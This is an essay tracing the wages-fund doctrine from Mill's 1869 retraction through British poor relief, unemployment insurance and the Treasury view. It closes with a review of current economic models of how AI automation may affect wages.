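Mill's new argument did more for unions than for people who needed relief. In 1848 he had already accepted that a tax on luxury spending could add to what workers received. His review of Thornton's book in the *Fortnightly Review* extended this reasoning from taxes to wages but left his main objection to guaranteed relief unchanged. The article states that nothing in the book affected the population principle, and that the number of workers still mattered more to each man's pay than the total sum they shared.

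Mill also kept a version of the argument that one trade gains at the expense of others. If employers raised prices to cover a pay rise won by a union, customers would have less to spend on other things. Workers without a union would usually lose, and he thought union members owed them some consideration. The argument no longer depended on a fixed fund, but it still applied to any scheme that raised one trade's pay by making its products more expensive.

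Thornton was harder on the poor than Mill was. He had written a book on overpopulation and still believed that population would outgrow the food supply if everyone had free access to the land. In a passage that Mill quotes at length, he argues that helping the unemployed may be a duty of charity but is not a duty of justice. In his view, private property had deprived the poor only of their share of what the land would have yielded if nobody had owned or tilled it, and that share was so small that the crumbs from rich men's tables were enough to repay it. A person could thus reject the wages fund completely and still deny that a displaced worker had any right to help.

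### Did Mill really retract?

Most historians believe that Mill abandoned the doctrine, but they disagree about why. Taussig calls his surrender hasty. He says that Mill wanted to oblige an old friend, cared more by then about the ethics of unions than about the mechanism of wages, and had never worked the theory out carefully enough to defend it. Taussig adds that Mill had never really held the rigid version of the doctrine that he gave up.

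Vint says that in the review Mill gave up both the fixed fund and the rule, which he had shared with McCulloch, that a union could win no more than the market would eventually have paid.

Forget (1991), in *John Stuart Mill, Francis Longe and William Thornton on Demand and Supply*, gives a political explanation for Mill's review of Thornton's book. Mill was campaigning to legalise unions and had expected the book to help. Hostile reviewers dismissed the whole book because of its economics. Friendly reviewers ignored its account of unions and announced that Thornton had refuted the theory of supply and demand, which was worse for Mill because he wanted to build the Liberal party's programme on orthodox political economy. He therefore wrote his review to endorse Thornton on unions and correct him on economics.

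Donoghue (1997) argues in *Mill's Affirmation of the Classical Wage Fund Doctrine* that Mill affirmed the doctrine in the review, which contradicts the premise that all these accounts share. He notes that no historian had questioned the usual interpretation before.

Mill's textbook gives this view some support. He kept the wages fund in the 1871 edition of the *Principles*. According to the preface, the new discussion of strikes and wages was not yet ripe for inclusion. Breit, in *The Wages Fund Controversy Revisited*, corrects two later writers who thought Mill had repudiated the doctrine in a revised edition. Students who used the standard textbook therefore continued to read a theory that Mill had said he could no longer defend.

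The review is still difficult to read as an affirmation of the doctrine. Mill pleaded "guilty" to having accepted the theory without the necessary qualifications, and he denied that the amount available for wages was fixed in any sense. He kept the slower connection between profits, saving and wages. In the second part he described the highest sustainable wage as one that allowed the country's capital to keep pace with its population. If the wages-fund doctrine means only that capital limits wages over a period of years, Mill affirmed it. But he explicitly gave up the claim that the sum was fixed in the current year, which people had used to argue against strikes.

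Mill's motives were probably mixed. The political explanation accounts well for the form and timing of the article, but his doubts were older than the controversy. On 1 January 1866 he wrote to Fawcett that he thought he could show, on sound economic principles, that wages could rise at the expense of profits. Longe's pamphlet came out that year and Thornton's book three years later. *W. T. Thornton* (1997) is suitably cautious in saying that people credit Thornton "rightly or wrongly" with changing Mill's mind.

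### Cairnes's defence

John Elliott Cairnes, a friend and follower of Mill, made the only serious attempt to save the doctrine in Britain, in *Some Leading Principles of Political Economy* (1874). He argued that capitalists' habits lead them to invest a fairly steady amount, that the nature of a country's industries determines how much of it has to go on buildings, machines and materials, and that the rest goes to wages. He wrote that an economic law describes what people will want to do in given circumstances, so he was not claiming that employers were physically unable to pay more.

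Cairnes imagined a capitalist with £10,000 who spends £5,000 on plant and materials and £5,000 on 100 workers at £50 each. Each worker therefore needs £50 worth of plant and materials. If the number of workers rises to 125 and each still needs as much, the capitalist would spend £6,250 on plant and materials and have £3,750 left for wages, or £30 per worker. Under the old formula, wages would still total £5,000, or £40 per worker. A growing workforce therefore lowers wages faster in Cairnes's version than in Mill's.

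The example assumes that the capitalist cannot find more than £10,000, which Thornton had questioned. Taussig complains that Cairnes never answered Thornton directly. Thornton had asked whether a union could get more out of employers this season. Cairnes replied that it could not permanently, because profits were already close to the minimum that would persuade people to invest, and lower profits would eventually mean less capital. He also admitted that an employer who had sunk a fortune in plant might be wise to give in to a well-funded strike. This concession meant that his wages fund was no longer fixed in the short run.

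Cairnes, the doctrine's last important British defender, had also moved a long way from Ricardo, who relied on population growth to bring wages back to their customary level. Cairnes expected investors to adjust first. If profits rose, people would save and invest more until profits fell again, and workers would keep what was left. He mentioned population only briefly and no longer relied on the principle that Malthus had used against relief.

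### Walker: workers are paid out of what they produce

In *The Wages Question* (1876), the American economist Francis Walker denied that wages came out of capital. English employers had enough capital to pay their workers every week, before they had sold the product, and he argued that economists had mistaken this convenience for a law of nature. Many employers in the United States held back much of their workers' pay until after the harvest, yet they paid higher wages than English employers. Walker concluded that the level of wages depended on the value of what workers were expected to produce, and that capital affected only when they were paid.

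Longe had made a similar point with coal. Merchants often bought it while it was still at the bottom of the pit and paid as soon as it reached the surface, so the mine owner could have the money before he paid the miners.

Walker illustrated his view with an example about machinery. A community has a capital of 100,000 and produces 10,000 a year, of which workers receive 7,000. New machines then raise production to 11,000. The machines do not increase the community's capital, and may even reduce it for a time because the old machines become worthless. According to the wages-fund doctrine, wages cannot rise until capitalists have saved part of the extra 1,000. Walker saw no reason for workers to wait, and thought they might get 700 of the extra 1,000 at once, or perhaps 690 or 710.

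He did not explain what would ensure that they got such a share. Larger production makes higher wages possible, but workers may wait a long time for them, as they did during Engels' pause, and those displaced by machines may not be the ones who get them.

Walker's most damaging criticism was that the formula counted a newcomer only as one more person sharing a fixed sum, when the newcomer's work also adds to what there is to share. In a country with plenty of land, 120 workers may produce more per head than 100 because they can divide up their tasks better. This was why American states competed for immigrants. Where land is scarce, five men will produce more than four but not a quarter more, so wages will fall, though more slowly than the formula implies. Walker also noted that the older view had been convenient for its supporters, making it "a positive pleasure to conduct a quarterly review"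 when workers were restless.

### Marginal productivity and Taussig's partial rescue

The marginal productivity theory, which eventually replaced the wages-fund doctrine, addressed Walker's question about the extra worker. Suppose that four men on a farm produce crops worth £200 a year and five produce £240. The fifth man adds £40, so the farmer gains by hiring him at any wage below that. If workers are equally good and can move freely between farms, competition will bring all their wages close to £40. The theory also explains a hand-loom weaver's low pay without a wages fund. When power looms lowered the price of cloth, a day's weaving by hand added less to an employer's sales.

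Under this theory, a minimum wage of £45 can still put the fifth man out of work, because he adds only £40. But the theory does not support the claim that relief must come out of other workers' pay, because it does not fix the total that workers and the unemployed can receive.

In 1871 the English economist William Stanley Jevons published his *Theory of Political Economy*, which explained prices by the usefulness of the last unit that people buy. Walker cited it to support his view that wages depend on how productive workers are, and noted that Jevons had called his own ideas "somewhat heretical". British economists did not widely accept the new approach until Alfred Marshall published his textbook in 1890. In the United States, John Bates Clark found the wages-fund doctrine so discredited that he could present his own theory of wages almost without discussing it.

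Breit argues that the doctrine disappeared because economists had turned to a different question, and that nobody had refuted it. The classical economists wanted to know how much an economy could pay all its workers while capital was growing, whereas their successors wanted to know why an employer hired one more worker or paid one worker more than another. Because the two theories answered different questions, a person could consistently believe both.

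Taussig tried to rescue what was true in the wages-fund doctrine. He pointed out that at any moment most people are working on things that nobody can use yet, such as ore, machines, half-built ships and cloth in a warehouse. A society's real income is therefore fixed within limits for a season, whatever happens to money wages. But this limit applies to everyone's income and does not reserve a particular part for workers. Taussig accepted this in his introduction to the 1932 reprint of *Wages and Capital*. He still defended his account of production, but he admitted that he had reacted too strongly against the doctrine's critics and said that economists should discard the term "wages fund".

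### Why the objections succeeded only then

Breit shows that the theory had early critics, so Walker was not quite right when he wrote in an encyclopaedia article, *Walker on the Wage Fund*, that it had stood unchallenged for nearly half a century. In 1826 Edward West, a judge in Bombay, argued that additional capital would not lead anyone to hire workers unless somebody wanted to buy the product. Tailors cannot make more coats without more cloth, he wrote, but the demand for coats does not depend on the quantity of cloth. If people want coats, manufacturers will soon make the cloth. Longe made the same argument the core of his case forty years later. In 1833 Richard Jones pointed out that a country's capital could grow without any increase in the demand for labour. A year later Mountifort Longfield, a professor in Dublin, explained wages by the value of what workers produced.

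Other economists ignored West and Longfield, two early critics of the doctrine, although both were able economists. Some of the other early critics deserved to be ignored. Godfrey Higgins, an archaeologist, objected that gold imports would increase the nation's capital without raising wages, but McCulloch had not counted gold as capital.

Breit argues that "it takes a theory to kill a theory", and that the early critics had no complete alternative to Ricardo's system. This may explain why the doctrine survived the 1830s and why it vanished from serious economics after 1890. It does not explain what happened in 1869, because Thornton had no alternative system either and Jevons's book was two years away.

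The quality of the arguments does not explain why economists gave up the doctrine either. Longe sent his pamphlet to Mill and Fawcett in 1866, and neither acknowledged it. When Mill accepted much the same objections from Thornton in 1869, Longe put a new title page on his unsold copies and mentioned Mill's retraction in a preface. A society of political economists then invited him to dinner. His case was no better than it had been in 1866, but Mill, who had written the standard textbook, now agreed with it.

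The biggest change by 1869 was in the position of the unions. Some had enough money to sustain a strike, so employers and officials had to take seriously the possibility that collective action could raise wages. Many union members had just gained the vote. Mill had won his seat in Parliament in 1865 with the help of George Odger, a union leader, and had declined the government's offer of a place on the Royal Commission. An economist who told union members that arithmetic made their efforts useless now had to expect an answer. The hand-loom weavers had never had such influence, although MPs who spoke for them in 1834 had also argued that wages depended on bargaining power.

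The retraction came too late to persuade the Commission, whose final report was in the newspapers by 18 March 1869, two months before the first part of Mill's review appeared. All ten commissioners agreed that Parliament should make unions legal. They differed mainly over which special criminal offences to keep, rather than over whether unions could raise wages.

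## From 1869 to unemployment insurance: did policy follow theory?

Officials made relief harder to get after Mill gave up the wages-fund doctrine in 1869. They had been more generous earlier in the 1860s, when the textbooks still taught it. This suggests that the doctrine was not the main obstacle to helping people out of work.

### The Lancashire Cotton Famine, 1861 to 1865

The American Civil War cut off most of the raw cotton that Lancashire's mills used. The mills used about 45,000 bales a week before the shortage and fewer than 7,000 in the worst weeks of autumn 1862. Boyer (1997), in *Poor Relief, Informal Assistance, and Short Time During the Lancashire Cotton Famine*, compared cotton use with weekly counts of people on poor relief in 23 districts. The number on relief rose from 47,000 in November 1861 to about 260,000 in December 1862.

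Boyer finds that the number of people on poor relief rose about four to six weeks after each fall in cotton use. This is plausible because families had so little saved. He estimates that the typical operative had less than £3 in a savings bank, and that a family of four needed almost 16s a week. The historian Lynne Kiesling had concluded that families lived on savings, relatives and charity for up to 14 months before they turned to the Poor Law in large numbers, but her figures covered only two dates a year and missed a steep rise that began in July 1862.

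Guardians and charities agreed that a person needed about 2s a week to stay healthy. Poor relief averaged less than 1s 6d, and guardians expected charity or relatives to supply the rest. The guardians could not easily pay more, because the local property they taxed had lost its income along with the cotton trade. The same weakness in the tax base had limited the relief given to hand-loom weavers in the 1820s.

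The Poor Law Board, which supervised the guardians, let them break its rules. In Manchester it allowed unemployed men to attend classes instead of breaking stones, and one trade union asked for its members to go to school. By 1863 the Board preferred offering men useful work for wages to keeping them idle or on pointless tasks. Parliament authorised £1,850,000 in loans to local authorities for sewers, roads, reservoirs and parks, and sent an engineer, Robert Rawlinson, to supervise.

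Grace's Guide's *Robert Rawlinson* reprints a newspaper summary of Rawlinson's final report, published in 1869. By March 1868 the towns had spent £1,629,000, sewered and paved 400 miles of streets, and drained 30,000 houses. The government borrowed at 3¼ per cent and lent at 3½, so it expected to lose nothing. About 13,000 cotton operatives worked on the schemes at an average of £33 15s a year, or 13s a week. They could live on that, but the lowest class of spinner had earned 21s 6d a week before the shortage, so the men had good reason to go back to the mills when cotton returned.

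As relief for the unemployed, the works were small and late. In 1863 one MP cited an official forecast that 400,000 people would be out of employment the following winter, and that the works would employ no more than 27,000 adults (Hansard). The Spectator reported in February 1864 that they had employed fewer cotton hands than expected. About a third of the workers were skilled men who had probably never been unemployed. The works did produce streets and sewers, but Rawlinson was judging his own scheme when he called it a great success.

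The wages-fund doctrine did not prevent any of this. Fawcett published his textbook in the year the works began. When the Chancellor of the Exchequer moved the first £1,200,000 of loans, he told the House he believed members generally agreed that the measure was wise (Hansard). The Manchester guardians did refuse to help the city hire paupers for its new reservoir, but the reason they gave was that paying wages would impair "the self-reliance of the poor".

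Officials sometimes reasoned from the ratio of capital to labour, but they reached opposite conclusions about emigration. In 1849 the same Manchester board asked for assisted emigration because labour tended to grow faster than capital could profitably employ it. In 1863 Charles Villiers, the president of the Poor Law Board, argued against spending public money on emigration because the country had so much capital and was adding to it so fast.

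### Stricter relief after 1869

By 1869 the central authorities had spent two decades relaxing the ban on outdoor relief for able-bodied people. Between 1847 and 1871, the number of unions where the ban applied without a labour test fell from 396 to 307, while the number that could give able-bodied men outdoor relief in return for work rose from 142 to 334.

George Goschen, a later successor to Villiers, began to reverse this. Rawlinson had sent him the final report on the Lancashire works, which recommended similar schemes for London. Instead, in a Minute of 20 November 1869, Goschen told the London guardians that relief was for "the actually destitute, and not in aid of wages", and proposed that charities should help people who still had some income. The Spectator described his plan for shared registers to stop people from collecting from both guardians and charities. The Holborn guardians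 replied that the relief they gave sick labourers' families would not keep them alive without charity. Under Goschen's division, they would have to support these families completely, at great cost to ratepayers, or risk letting them starve (The Spectator).

Three months later Joshua Fielden, whose father had drafted the weavers' bill of 1835, challenged Goschen in the Commons, complaining that the poor believed they had to sell their furniture before they could get relief. Goschen answered that an able-bodied man should not receive parish support while he had means of his own. He said pauperism had grown because the administration was "too lax", and that easy money from the rates tempted people to stay on them (Hansard).

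This was the 1834 report's argument about idleness, and Mill's retraction had not touched it.

In December 1871 the new Local Government Board told its inspectors to press guardians to restrict outdoor relief. Boyer reports that the number of people receiving it fell by a third between 1871 and 1876, during what historians call the Crusade Against Outrelief. Most of those who lost it cannot have been unemployed men. On 1 January 1873 the official count of able-bodied men on outdoor relief, with their wives and children, was 85,386, of whom only 1,339 were unemployed men. Far more of the men were sick or had sickness in the family.

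Guardians cooperated partly to save money. MacKinnon (1987), in *English Poor Law Policy and the Crusade Against Outrelief*, points out that very few people who were refused outdoor relief would enter a workhouse. From 1871, for example, other London unions could send able-bodied applicants to the Poplar workhouse in east London, where they picked oakum and pounded stones under strict discipline. It had room for 768 people but held only 166 at the end of 1872. The guardians took the empty beds as a sign that the test worked, but nobody recorded what happened to the people who stayed away.

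### From municipal works to the Act of 1905

The Board kept to these rules through the slump of 1879–81, when the only tasks it could suggest for the unemployed were breaking stones and picking oakum. On 9 February 1886, the day after a demonstration of unemployed workers in London ended in a riot, the Board told the Holborn guardians to hire a stoneyard.

Joseph Chamberlain had become the Board's president only days before. On 15 March he sent guardians a circular about workers who usually had regular jobs and did not normally ask for relief. He urged town councils to give them paid work on streets, sewers, cemeteries and recreation grounds, at slightly less than ordinary wages. The money would not come from the poor rate, so the men would avoid what the circular called the "stigma of pauperism" and keep their votes, which people on poor relief lost. Ritsumeikan University's *Chamberlain*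 calls this a major innovation, because the government had recognised unemployment as a problem and dealt with it outside the Poor Law.

In practice the circular changed less than this suggests. It gave councils no money and did not require them to do anything. When the Board asked the Poplar guardians in 1887 what they had done about it, they answered that they had found no exceptional measures necessary. Chamberlain also left out the conditions that had made the Lancashire works manageable. The Lancashire towns had recruited mill workers who had better-paid jobs to return to, rather than offering work to all the unemployed. The 1886 circular had no rule to keep out casual labourers, for whom a few days of street cleaning might be one more odd job. Successive presidents of the Board still sent out much the same advice in the 1890s.

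In 1905 a Conservative government passed the Unemployed Workmen Act, which turned the advice into a system. Local distress committees could find people temporary work, send them to farm colonies, help them move or emigrate, and set up labour exchanges to match workers with employers. People who received this help were not classed as paupers. Local rates paid for the committees' running costs, the exchanges and the emigrants' fares, but wages had to come from charity or a national government grant. The Act thus rested on the idea that a man might need help through no fault of his own, but it provided no regular source of money to employ him.

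### Beveridge and the two reports of 1909

William Beveridge, a young lawyer and journalist who had worked at a settlement house in east London, thought that relief works treated the wrong problem. Around 1905 he planned a book called *The Unemployed: An Economic Question*, but he published it in 1909 as *Unemployment: A Problem of Industry*. Komine (2002), in *The Making of Unemployment [1909]*, and other historians of economics consider the change significant. Earlier writers had sorted unemployed people into types, such as the deserving and the idle. Beveridge instead classified the causes of unemployment, as Komine (2017) explains. He identified changes in the structure of industry (including new machinery), fluctuations in trade, and the reserves of labour that employers kept near their gates.

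The third cause was his most original. Suppose that each of ten wharves needs between 50 and 100 men a day, and each keeps 100 waiting. A thousand men then depend on the docks. If the wharves are busy on different days and together never need more than 800, at least 200 men are out of work every day, however hard they try. A labour exchange serving all ten wharves could meet their needs with 800 men and give those men steadier work. The other 200 would have to leave the docks and would need help to do so.

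Beveridge worked from trade unions' records of the benefits they paid to unemployed members and from the reports of distress committees, according to the preface of a later book by the economist G. D. N. Worswick. He rejected overpopulation as the cause of unemployment, since the population and real wages had risen together. But he did not replace the old economics with a new theory of wages. His main proposals were a national system of labour exchanges and insurance to support people between jobs.

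A Royal Commission on the Poor Laws, at work since 1905, produced two rival reports in February 1909. The majority wanted to abolish the boards of guardians but keep a reformed system of public assistance that worked closely with charities. Four members, including Beatrice Webb and the Poplar guardian George Lansbury, wanted to abolish the Poor Law altogether. Both groups supported labour exchanges and some form of unemployment insurance.

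The Minority Report went further on the demand for labour, proposing that the government hold back about £40 million of its own orders over ten years and place them when private trade was slack. The government would have bought much the same things but at different times. A speaker in *The abolition of destitution and unemployment* supported the plan as a way to steady demand and so help prevent depressions.

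Campaigners also saw that exchanges and insurance would not help everybody. One argued that even a socialist government would have to find jobs for men displaced by a new machine or process. The hand-loom weavers had faced the same problem, and the laws of the next two years did little about it.

### Minimum wages and unemployment insurance

Winston Churchill, as president of the Board of Trade, introduced the Trade Boards Act of 1909. It set up boards of employers, workers and independent members to fix legal minimum wages in four badly paid trades: ready-made tailoring, cardboard box-making, machine-made lace and chain-making. These trades employed about 200,000 people, most of them women. Churchill argued, much as supporters of the 1835 bill had, that where workers had no union, "the good employer is undercut by the bad". Unlike the 1835 bill, the Act let independent members settle disagreements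 and gave inspectors power to enforce the rates.

An early test came in chain-making, where the new minimum of 2½d an hour almost doubled many women's pay. In 1910 they had to strike for ten weeks before all their employers would pay it. In a study published in 1914, the historian R. H. Tawney found little sign that the higher rates had destroyed jobs. But one trade in good years is weak evidence about minimum wages in general, and workers who made chain by hand did not yet have to compete with a machine as cheap as the power loom.

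The National Insurance Act of 1911 created compulsory unemployment insurance, alongside a larger scheme for sickness. It covered about two and a quarter million workers in building, shipbuilding, engineering and a few related industries, where employment rose and fell with the seasons or the state of trade. According to the Health Foundation, a worker and his employer each contributed 2½d for a week of employment, the state added a third of their combined amount, and the worker could draw 7s a week when unemployed.

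Several rules limited what he could get:

- He received nothing for the first week of unemployment, and no more than 15 weeks' benefit in a year.
- Each week of benefit required five weekly contributions.
- Workers under 17 got nothing, and 17-year-olds got half.
- A man could not claim if he lost his work through a trade dispute at his own workplace (Hansard's *National Insurance Bill* (1911)).

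The benefit was small. A family of five on 7s had less than 1s 5d a head, which in money terms was no more than the cotton operatives had received from the guardians in 1862. The main improvement was in the conditions attached to it. An insured man had a right to his benefit, did not have to sell his furniture, and kept his home and his vote.

The contributions also gave employers a reason to keep men on, because the *National Insurance Act 1911* let an employer recover part of what he had paid for workers he employed continuously. The old Poor Law had given grain farmers an incentive to lay men off.

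But the Act would have done little for a hand-loom weaver. It left out textiles, and 15 weeks' benefit was little use to someone whose trade was disappearing. The scheme's designers expected most claimants to return to the same kind of work. It did not pay workers to learn a different trade, though the labour exchanges, which opened in 1910, could direct them to vacancies.

### Why policy changed

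Public works came in 1863 and stricter relief from 1869, an order that counts heavily against the idea that the new economics caused the shift in policy. Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the next generation, gave part of the reason when he told a royal commission in 1893 that economists no longer believed that taxing the rich to help workers would only increase their numbers and lower wages later, but that this change had not yet reached people who wrote about the Poor Law. If he was right, the old theory went on influencing officials for two decades after economists had dropped it. Its decline may then have helped the reformers of 1905 to 1911 by depriving their opponents of expert support. Dixon (1996) sees a closer connection and treats theory and reform, from Ricardo to Keynes, as parts of one history, a view that fits the long run better than it fits any particular Act.

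A wider electorate is a stronger explanation, but it cannot be enough alone, because the Crusade followed within a few years of Parliament giving the vote to many urban workers in 1867. The next large extension, in 1884, came just before Chamberlain's circular, in which he took care to protect unemployed men's votes. Local voting may have mattered as much. In 1894 Parliament abolished the extra votes that wealthier ratepayers had in elections for guardians, and the rule that candidates had to own or occupy property above a certain value. Poplar, which had run the harshest workhouse in London in the 1870s, sent unemployed men to a farm colony in 1904 and supported their families at home.

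Organised labour clearly influenced the Act of 1911. Unions could pay the state benefit to their own members, and *National Insurance Against Sickness and Unemployment*, an explanation of the bill, describes a further subsidy of one-sixth for unions that paid benefits from their own funds. The election of 29 Labour MPs in 1906 had also made it hard for the Liberal government to ignore unemployment. But Labour had asked for a right to work or maintenance, and got contributory insurance instead. The TUC Library's *The National Insurance Act of 1911* (1911) records opposition to making workers contribute, when taxes alone had paid for old age pensions since 1908. Pressure from labour is therefore a better explanation for the government's decision to act than for the scheme it chose.

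The social surveys of the period often get too much credit for unemployment insurance. Charles Booth found that about 31 per cent of Londoners were poor, and in 1901 Seebohm Rowntree put the figure for York at 28 per cent. These results made it hard to blame poverty mainly on drink and idleness. But among families who could not afford bare necessities, Rowntree traced only about 5 per cent of cases to unemployment or irregular work, and more than half to low pay in regular jobs. His survey was a better argument for the Trade Boards Act than for insurance, and it appeared fifteen years after Chamberlain's circular.

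Reformers borrowed openly from abroad. Beveridge studied Germany's labour exchanges and its compulsory insurance in 1907, and Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, went to see the German system the following year. Reformers copied the trade boards from wages boards that the Australian colony of Victoria had set up in 1896. But Germany had no national unemployment insurance until 1927, so Britain had no national model for that part of the Act.

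Political pressure was probably the main reason governments acted, but Beveridge's research and foreign examples had more influence on the policies they chose. Economic theory seems to have mattered least in this period, although the Treasury would soon put a version of the old argument to ministers.

### The Treasury view

Ralph Hawtrey, a Treasury official, criticised the Minority Report's plan for public works in *Good and Bad Trade* (1913). He argued that government borrowing to pay for such works takes savings that somebody else would have invested. In the 1920s this became known as the Treasury view. Churchill, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons in April 1929 that state borrowing and spending could as a rule create "very little additional employment".

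Suppose people save £400 million a year, borrowers invest all of it, and each £1 million invested employs 5,000 people for a year.

1. The government borrows £100 million to build roads, which employs 500,000 people.
2. Only £300 million is left for factories, houses and other private projects.
3. Private investment therefore employs 500,000 fewer people than before.
4. Total employment has not changed.

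By this reasoning, the Lancashire loans of 1863 had created no work for the country as a whole.

| | Wages-fund doctrine | Treasury view |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed sum | Capital that employers have set aside for wages | Savings available for investment |
| Who competes for it | Workers | Private borrowers and the government |
| The policy in question | Relief, minimum wages and strikes | Public works paid for by borrowing |
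| The predicted result | One worker's gain is another's loss | A job on the roads replaces a job elsewhere |
| What would refute it | Employers or taxpayers pay by consuming less | Some savings are idle, or would have gone abroad |

The two arguments have the same form, but the Treasury view was narrower. It concerned money that the government borrowed from savers, which was the least favourable case under Mill's reasoning about taxes. It did not imply that relief was useless or that a union could not raise wages.

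Hawtrey also explained the limit differently, by credit rather than the size of the last harvest. He accepted that public works would raise employment if banks created new credit to pay for them, but he thought the new credit would have the same effect without the works. The Bank of England could not expand credit freely, because Britain had returned to the gold standard in 1925 and easy credit would have led to a loss of gold. The limit was therefore the result of a policy that could be changed.

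In 1929 the Liberals, led by Lloyd George, promised to cut unemployment sharply through a programme of roads, housing and telephones. More than a million people were out of work, and about a tenth of insured workers had been unemployed for most of the previous eight years. John Maynard Keynes and Hubert Henderson, two economists who supported the Liberals, defended the promise in a pamphlet, *Can Lloyd George Do It?*

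They first pointed out that the Treasury's argument applied equally to private investment. If the amount available to invest was fixed, a company that built a new factory could not add to employment either, because it would take the money from some other project. Yet everyone regarded new private investment as good for employment.

Keynes and Henderson then named three sources of money for public works that would not reduce other investment at home. The first was unemployment benefit. If each of 500,000 people had been drawing £50 a year, employing them would save £25 million, or a quarter of the cost of a £100 million programme. The second was savings that were going to waste because tight credit kept businesses from borrowing and investing them. The third was money that British savers would otherwise have lent abroad. They added that men with new jobs would spend their wages and so create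 work for others, but they did not try to calculate how much.

The third source, reduced lending abroad, could cost jobs in the export trades, because foreigners spent part of what they borrowed on British goods. The argument therefore depended heavily on the second source, wasted saving, which nobody had measured. But with so many people idle for so long, it was hard to believe that the country was already using all its resources. Treasury officials increasingly turned to practical objections, such as the time needed to plan roads and buy land.

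Keynes and Henderson had shown that public works could add to employment, but not that £100 million would create 500,000 extra jobs. The Liberals came third in the election that May, so they could not test the estimate.

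## What current economic models of AI and work assume and predict

Most economists who forecast how AI will affect work use a task model, which treats production as many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying bricks. Firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever costs less. Unlike McCulloch, these economists do not assume a fixed sum for wages, but they do hold other things fixed, such as the supply of machines or the kinds of work AI can do. Their predictions range from steadily rising wages to a collapse in wages because their assumptions differ.

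### The task model

The basic equation resembles the wages-fund formula:

average wage = (output × labour's share of output) ÷ number of workers

The equation is true by definition. It becomes a theory only when an economist explains how AI affects output and labour's share. Automation lowers the demand for labour because the money that used to pay workers for a task now goes to the owner of a machine. Higher productivity raises the demand for labour because demand for the tasks that people still do grows as the economy gets richer. New tasks for people also raise it.

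Suppose that 1,000 workers produce $100 million a year and receive 60 per cent of it.

| | Output | Labour's share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100m | 60% | $60,000 |
| Automation with a small productivity gain | $105m | 54% | $56,700 |
| Automation with a large productivity gain | $115m | 54% | $62,100 |
| Small productivity gain, plus new tasks for workers | $105m | 58% | $60,900 |

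Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed much of the modern version of the model, call the second row "so-so automation". If a machine does a job for 5 per cent less than workers did, the whole wage bill for that job moves to the machine's owner, but the economy gains only the 5 per cent. Horrocks's power loom of 1803 may have been an example, since by Allen's figures it was barely profitable.

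New tasks are the hardest part to forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated tasks between 1987 and 2017. In an MIT interview, *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu asked where the new tasks would come from with generative AI and answered, "I don't think we know those yet."

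### Acemoglu's forecast of 2024

Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024 and published in 2025. He estimated the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. Studies suggested that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, and that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would rise by no more than 0.66 per cent over the decade. He expected GDP to rise by about 1 per cent.

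Acemoglu's ten-year forecast period is not over, but his inputs already look dated. His estimate of exposed tasks came from 2023, and the 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 per cent of all work. With the savings they assume, this would already have raised productivity by 0.25 to 0.4 per cent, roughly half of Acemoglu's total for ten years. In the lowest of their three scenarios, AI does 4 per cent of all work by 2030, which is close to Acemoglu's figure but several years earlier.

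Official statistics are so far consistent with Acemoglu's forecast. According to Zhao (2026), who reported a Harvard discussion for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, total factor productivity had not risen noticeably by September 2026. At that event Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. That is more than twenty times Acemoglu's yearly figure, though labour productivity is a broader measure than the one he used. McCrory based his estimate on the time Claude's users save on their tasks, so it depends on the rest of the economy coming to use AI as they do. If Acemoglu's forecast proves right, the reason will probably be slow adoption, since AI can already do far more than the studies he relied on assumed.

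### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what would happen to wages as AI approached the ability to do everything people can do. They break work into very small mental operations and assume that the set of operations never changes. In the model, a new job such as writing instructions for AI only recombines old operations, like setting a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. An AI that could do all the operations could therefore do the new job too. This assumption rules out new tasks as a lasting source of work for people, which accounts for much of the difference between this model's predictions and more hopeful ones.

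The tasks complement each other, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, people can do 100 units of work, and machines can do 300.

1. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, they put 6 units into each. People put 2 units into each of the other 50. The tasks that need people hold back production, so wages are high.
2. When machines can do 75 tasks, they put 4 units into each, and people also put 4 units into each of the remaining 25. Labour is no longer scarce.
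3. When machines can do more than 75, the remaining tasks do not need everybody. Some people have to work on automated tasks, where a unit of their work is worth only as much as a machine's. Competition brings all wages down to that level.

Wages can therefore collapse while a quarter of all tasks still need people. More machines delay the collapse. If there were enough machines to do 600 units of work instead of 300, the collapse would not begin until machines were able to do about 86 tasks. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

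Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race:

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Steady, and never complete | Grows about 2% a year | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Grows much faster | Rise, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Grows about ten times as fast as in business as usual | Collapse |
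| Burst of automation | Fast at first, with a long tail of difficult tasks | Surges | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

Once automation is complete, a unit of human work earns the same as a unit of machine work. With 100 units of human work and 300 of machine work, labour's share would be 25 per cent, and it would keep falling as firms built more machines. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, though the loss of output would grow. Reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people would also keep labour scarce.

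Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, even though he too assumes that AI can do every kind of work. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. Because computing power has other uses, using it to replace a worker has a cost, and the worker's wage cannot exceed that cost. If the computing power needed for an hour of accounting costs $15, no firm will pay an accountant more than $15 an hour. The wage does not fall to zero, but it stops rising with the economy. Output grows as fast as computing power, and labour's share of it approaches zero.

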